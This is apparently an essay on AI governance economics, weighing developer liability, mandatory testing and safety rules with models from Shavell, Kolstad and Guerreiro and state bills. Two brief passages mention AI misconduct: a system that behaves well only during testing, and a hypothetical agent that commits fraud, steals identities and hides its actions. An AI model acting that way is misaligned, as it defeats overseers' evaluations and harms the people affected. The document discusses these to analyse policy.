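| Who knows more? | The developer, which can study users' conversations | The developer knows the model, but governments may know more about attackers and their targets | Nobody knows the risk well, and developers may underestimate it |
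| Can the developer pay? | Usually, if it is large | For an attack on one hospital, but perhaps not for attacks on forty | No |
| Will victims sue? | Many do | Few, because they may not know that the attacker used a model | Courts may not be working |
| What does each system cost to run? | Lawsuits are expensive, but so are detailed rules for every kind of conversation | One test before release can address many attacks, while each lawsuit has to prove causation again | Rules need to cover only a few developers |
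| Best main tool | Liability | Required tests and safeguards, with liability in support | Safety rules, with power to block a model |
| What reporting adds | Patterns that no single family could see | Warnings for other developers and likely targets | Evidence for officials to act on |

Liability is the best main tool for chatbot injuries only if the developer can pay. OpenAI could probably survive thousands of claims, but Character.AI went bankrupt while claims were still possible. Money also can't fully compensate for a death. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that, for risks potential victims can partly avoid, negligence liability alone is inefficient when compensation is only partial. The best policy may then combine liability with a safety standard, which for chatbots might be a required age check. The main drawbacks of liability here are legal fees and,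 if chatbots are like medical devices, slower releases of the type of product people are suing over.

Required testing could be worth its cost as a way to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. The Future Society estimates that an outside evaluation costs €410,000, which is small compared with the cost of a single serious attack. Delay matters more than this fee, because the developer would lose about $23 million if the evaluation held up the model in the $50 billion example for a week. Testing would need to remove about a twentieth of the risk to justify that delay.

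Safety rules for catastrophes could be worth a much longer delay. In the earlier example of a catastrophe with an expected cost of $1 billion, a three-month delay that cost $300 million would be worthwhile if it removed at least 30% of the risk. Ordinary liability wouldn't cause that delay, and Weil's punitive damages would only if smaller accidents happened first and developers could pay what they owed.

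### Using liability and safety rules together

Governments can use more than one tool. Shavell modelled a group of companies that could cause different amounts of harm. Each company knows how dangerous it is, but the government knows only the range, so it has to set the same safety standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous ones.

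Liability leads the more dangerous companies to take more care, but usually not enough. If h is the harm a company could cause, y is its assets and q is the chance that someone sues, it chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + q·p(x)·min(h, y)

The last part means that the company pays for the harm or loses its assets, whichever is smaller.

When Shavell combined a safety standard with liability, the standard set a minimum for the least dangerous companies, and the threat of lawsuits led the others to do more. The best minimum was therefore lower than it would have been without liability. In his numerical example, where companies could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, the best standard without liability required each company to spend $86.12 on precautions.

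| Company's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better tool if used alone | Best minimum with both tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Safety rule | $86.12 |

In the last row, liability makes no difference, because no company would spend more than $86.12 to avoid a lawsuit. Liability may similarly do little to make AI developers guard against cyberattacks and catastrophes. If so, weak liability is a reason for stricter safety rules, and stronger liability would allow the government to relax them. Developers of less dangerous models would then face less delay.

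Shavell also considered the case where the government knows something about the risk that companies don't. Security agencies might know, for example, that criminals are planning to use AI models against hospitals. The government should set a higher safety standard if companies underestimate the danger, but no standard at all if they overestimate it enough, because fear of lawsuits already makes them too careful.

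### When nobody knows what courts will require

Developers may also take the wrong amount of care because they can't predict what a court will call reasonable. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that safety rules can sometimes correct this. In their model, every victim sues and the company can always pay, so liability's only flaw is uncertainty about the legal standard. They also assume that the company knows exactly what the safety rule requires and that the government enforces it perfectly.

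Suppose a developer thinks a court is equally likely to find it careless or careful, almost whatever it does. A precaution that costs $1 million and prevents $1.5 million of expected harm will save the developer only $750,000 in expected damages, so the developer won't take it. Kolstad and colleagues give genetic engineering as an example of a technology with this much uncertainty. AI now seems similar, because courts have few precedents for it.

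A little uncertainty about how a court will rule can instead lead a developer to take more care than society needs. Suppose the expected harm is $100 million, and another $1 million of testing would cut the chance of a court finding the developer careless from 10% to 5%. The tests would reduce its expected liability by about $5 million, so it would gain by running them even if they prevented only $500,000 of harm.

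A legal minimum can help in the first case but not in the second. Suppose a developer thinks a court might require anything from zero to six weeks of outside testing, with every length equally likely. If it tests for two weeks, it has a 67% chance of falling short. A law then sets a minimum of one week, and the developer assumes no court will accept less. The range is now one to six weeks, so two weeks of testing has an 80% chance of falling short. Each extra week now reduces that chance by 20 percentage points instead of 17, which gives the developer more reason to go beyond the minimum.

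For this reason, Kolstad and colleagues recommend setting the minimum below the ideal level of care. If a developer is already too careful, any minimum high enough to change its decision makes matters worse. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998), a later comment, found that the original argument needed one more assumption, which it describes as mild.

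A law that only required disclosure wouldn't set a minimum standard. California's SB 53 doesn't set one for testing either, because each developer writes the safety framework it has to follow.

### Mandatory testing with liability

Testing and liability can make each other more effective. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models AI systems whose harm to other people is very uncertain. In the model, neither mandatory testing nor government approval is enough to produce the best outcome for society. But when tests are cheap, combining mandatory testing with developer liability comes close to that outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm.

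In an invented example, a model will earn its developer $2 billion but has a 10% chance of having a flaw that would cause $10 billion of harm. A $100 million test would reveal the flaw. The developer thinks the chance is only 2% and could be made to pay at most $3 billion. It skips the test because it expects to net $1.94 billion that way, compared with $1.86 billion if it runs the test and cancels a flawed model.

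If the law requires the test and the test finds the flaw, the developer will cancel the release, because releasing the model would earn it $2 billion but make it pay $3 billion in damages. Without liability, it would release the model despite the result. If courts could make it pay only $1 billion, liability wouldn't stop the release, and the government would need the power to block it.

In the May 2026 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage policy. Some AI systems go straight to the public, and others first go through a limited trial that determines whether they are released or withdrawn. In this version of the model, the policy achieves the best outcome for society. A tax equal to the expected harm doesn't, because developers disagree about the risks and the government can't observe what they believe. Both versions depend on informative trials or tests, so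 an AI system that behaved well only during testing could pass under either.

### Whether liability should come first

Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, with other policies filling the gaps. In a 2024 article that Weil summarises in his reply, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued instead that liability has an important supporting role, but should mostly fill gaps until the government has adequate safety rules.

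They doubted that liability could deal with very large harms, and thought that courts might adapt too slowly to new technology. Some developers might also press ahead irrationally despite the threat of lawsuits. Weil answers that a legislature could settle the liability rules before any case reached court, since developers respond to what they expect to pay. Under his insurance requirement, a cautious insurer would also have to agree before a release.

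The two sides also disagree about innovation. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung worried that strict liability would discourage it. Weil thinks safety rules would discourage it at least as much for the same reduction in risk, because officials know less about the technology than developers do and will make some rules too strict and others too lax. He expects liable developers to adopt most of the clearly worthwhile precautions without rules requiring them. He also argues that rules are poor at encouraging new safety methods, which are needed because nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe.

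Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung suggested the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a possible model for AI. The act limited the liability of American nuclear operators and required them to buy insurance up to the limit. Weil replies that officials know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so they can use rules to control the risk that the limit leaves uncovered, but that they have no such rules for AI. He also blames strict regulation for almost entirely stopping the development of nuclear energy after 1974.

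Weil accepts that liability has gaps. Courts can't easily award damages for election disinformation. American judgments may not be enforceable against developers in China without a treaty between the two countries. A foreign government might steal a model even from a developer with strong reasons to protect it, so Weil would accept some security rules and direct government help. He also thinks that openly published models may need their own regulation.

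Weil compares rules written by imperfect officials with a liability system that doesn't exist and would need strict liability, a new kind of punitive damages, and far more insurance than developers can buy now. Under current law, developers may expect to pay for too little of the harm to take the precautions he has in mind. But his opponents rely on a capable regulator with authority over frontier models, which the United States also lacks. Shavell's tests favour liability for frequent injuries that victims can trace, and regulation for catastrophes.

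### State lawsuits and small developers

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, worries that different liability rules in each state would hold back innovation and put small developers at a disadvantage. According to Weil, Frazier also thinks that judges and state governments lack the expertise to apply such rules consistently. In 2025, Frazier supported a ten-year ban on many state AI regulations, which was then part of a House budget bill.

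Weil replies that liability varies less between states than other regulation does, because the basic elements of negligence are much the same everywhere and strict liability gives a developer the same incentive in every state. Weil agrees that officials know too little about AI, but sees this as a reason to prefer liability, because it leaves the choice of precautions to developers.

A Rhode Island bill, SB 358, shows what a narrow state rule might look like. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user couldn't have foreseen this, and the victims may not be able to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, so they might recover nothing. SB 358 would make the developer liable for conduct that would justify a lawsuit if a human had done it, as long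 as neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct.

This rule could help small companies that build products on someone else's model, because responsibility for unforeseeable conduct would pass to the model's developer. It could hurt a small company that trains its own model. Weil's reply to Frazier also doesn't address the cost of defending lawsuits, which depends little on a company's size. Even if every state had identical rules, a startup with cases in five states would have to pay lawyers in all five.

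The risk of too many lawsuits depends on the kind of harm. Weil and Arnold worry least about liability for extreme events, which are rare and easy to recognise. They worry more about fields such as healthcare, where patients often have bad outcomes even when everyone has been careful. They would let developers and their customers divide or waive liability between themselves by contract, but not take away outsiders' right to sue. A medical startup and its supplier could then agree on who pays for a patient's injury, but the patient could still sue.

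### Whether delay is a cost

Lost profit overstates what society loses when a developer waits. In the earlier example, the developer loses $100 million a month, but $60 million of that comes from customers who switch to rivals. The rivals earn that money instead, and the customers still have a model to use. Society loses the other $40 million, plus any value users would have received beyond what they paid.

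The first month of waiting prevents $197 million of expected harm, so it is good for society unless users lose more than $157 million of benefits. For many models, users would probably lose less than that, because an older version could do most of the same work. But if the new model would help doctors save 20 more patients a month, the delay would do more harm than good. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so those lives would be worth $200 million.

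Waiting can also fail to prevent the expected harm if customers switch to a less careful rival. OpenAI has said that its own pause put it at a disadvantage, but in September 2026 it recommended that all developers prepare safety documents before continuing large training runs. These positions are consistent, because the recommended delay would apply to every developer. Liability doesn't fully solve the problem of less careful rivals, because American courts have limited power over developers abroad.

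A delay reduces risk only if someone uses the time to do so. Weil says that slowing down to make a system safe is often desirable. A developer that waits three days for an employee to finish a report gains nothing from the wait. If it spends two months fixing dangerous behaviour, the model it releases may be much safer. Hospitals could also use those two months to repair their software, but only if the developer warned them what the model could do.

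The effect of a delay also depends on whether the developer postpones a release or the research itself. If it holds back a release but keeps using the model to build a more powerful one, it postpones the current model's risks without giving anyone more time to prepare for the next model's. Delaying research does give people that time, but it also postpones every product that would have come from the research, including safer ones. It postpones some safety work too, because some behaviour appears only after further training and engineers can't study it before then.

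### Delaying the most dangerous models

Delaying every model equally is an expensive way to reduce risk. Suppose ten models are ready for release, and each month of delay costs $100 million per model. Nine are harmless and the tenth is the model from the $50 billion example. A rule that makes all ten wait three weeks for safety work costs about $700 million and prevents about $150 million of expected harm. Under full liability, the nine harmless models go out immediately and the dangerous one waits 1.8 months, which costs about $180 million and prevents $300 million of harm.

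This result depends on the developer knowing which model is dangerous and expecting to pay for the harm. If it expected to pay for only 20% of the harm, it would release all ten models immediately. The three-week rule would then prevent more harm than liability would, but it would cost much more than the harm it prevented. A rule that held back only the dangerous model for three weeks would prevent the same $150 million of harm for about $70 million.

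Officials therefore need a cheap way to decide which models should wait. They could require tests during training, when testing doesn't have to delay the release, and hold back only the models that test as dangerous. The two-stage policy in the latest paper by Guerreiro and colleagues is similar because it puts only some systems through a trial.

Current laws set thresholds mainly by a developer's revenue and the computing used in training, which are easy to measure but are weak evidence of what a particular model can do. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, and want governments to be able to replace the measure itself when it stops working. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would delay fewer harmless models, but it would also give developers a reason to test less thoroughly, unless the law specified the tests or someone else ran them.
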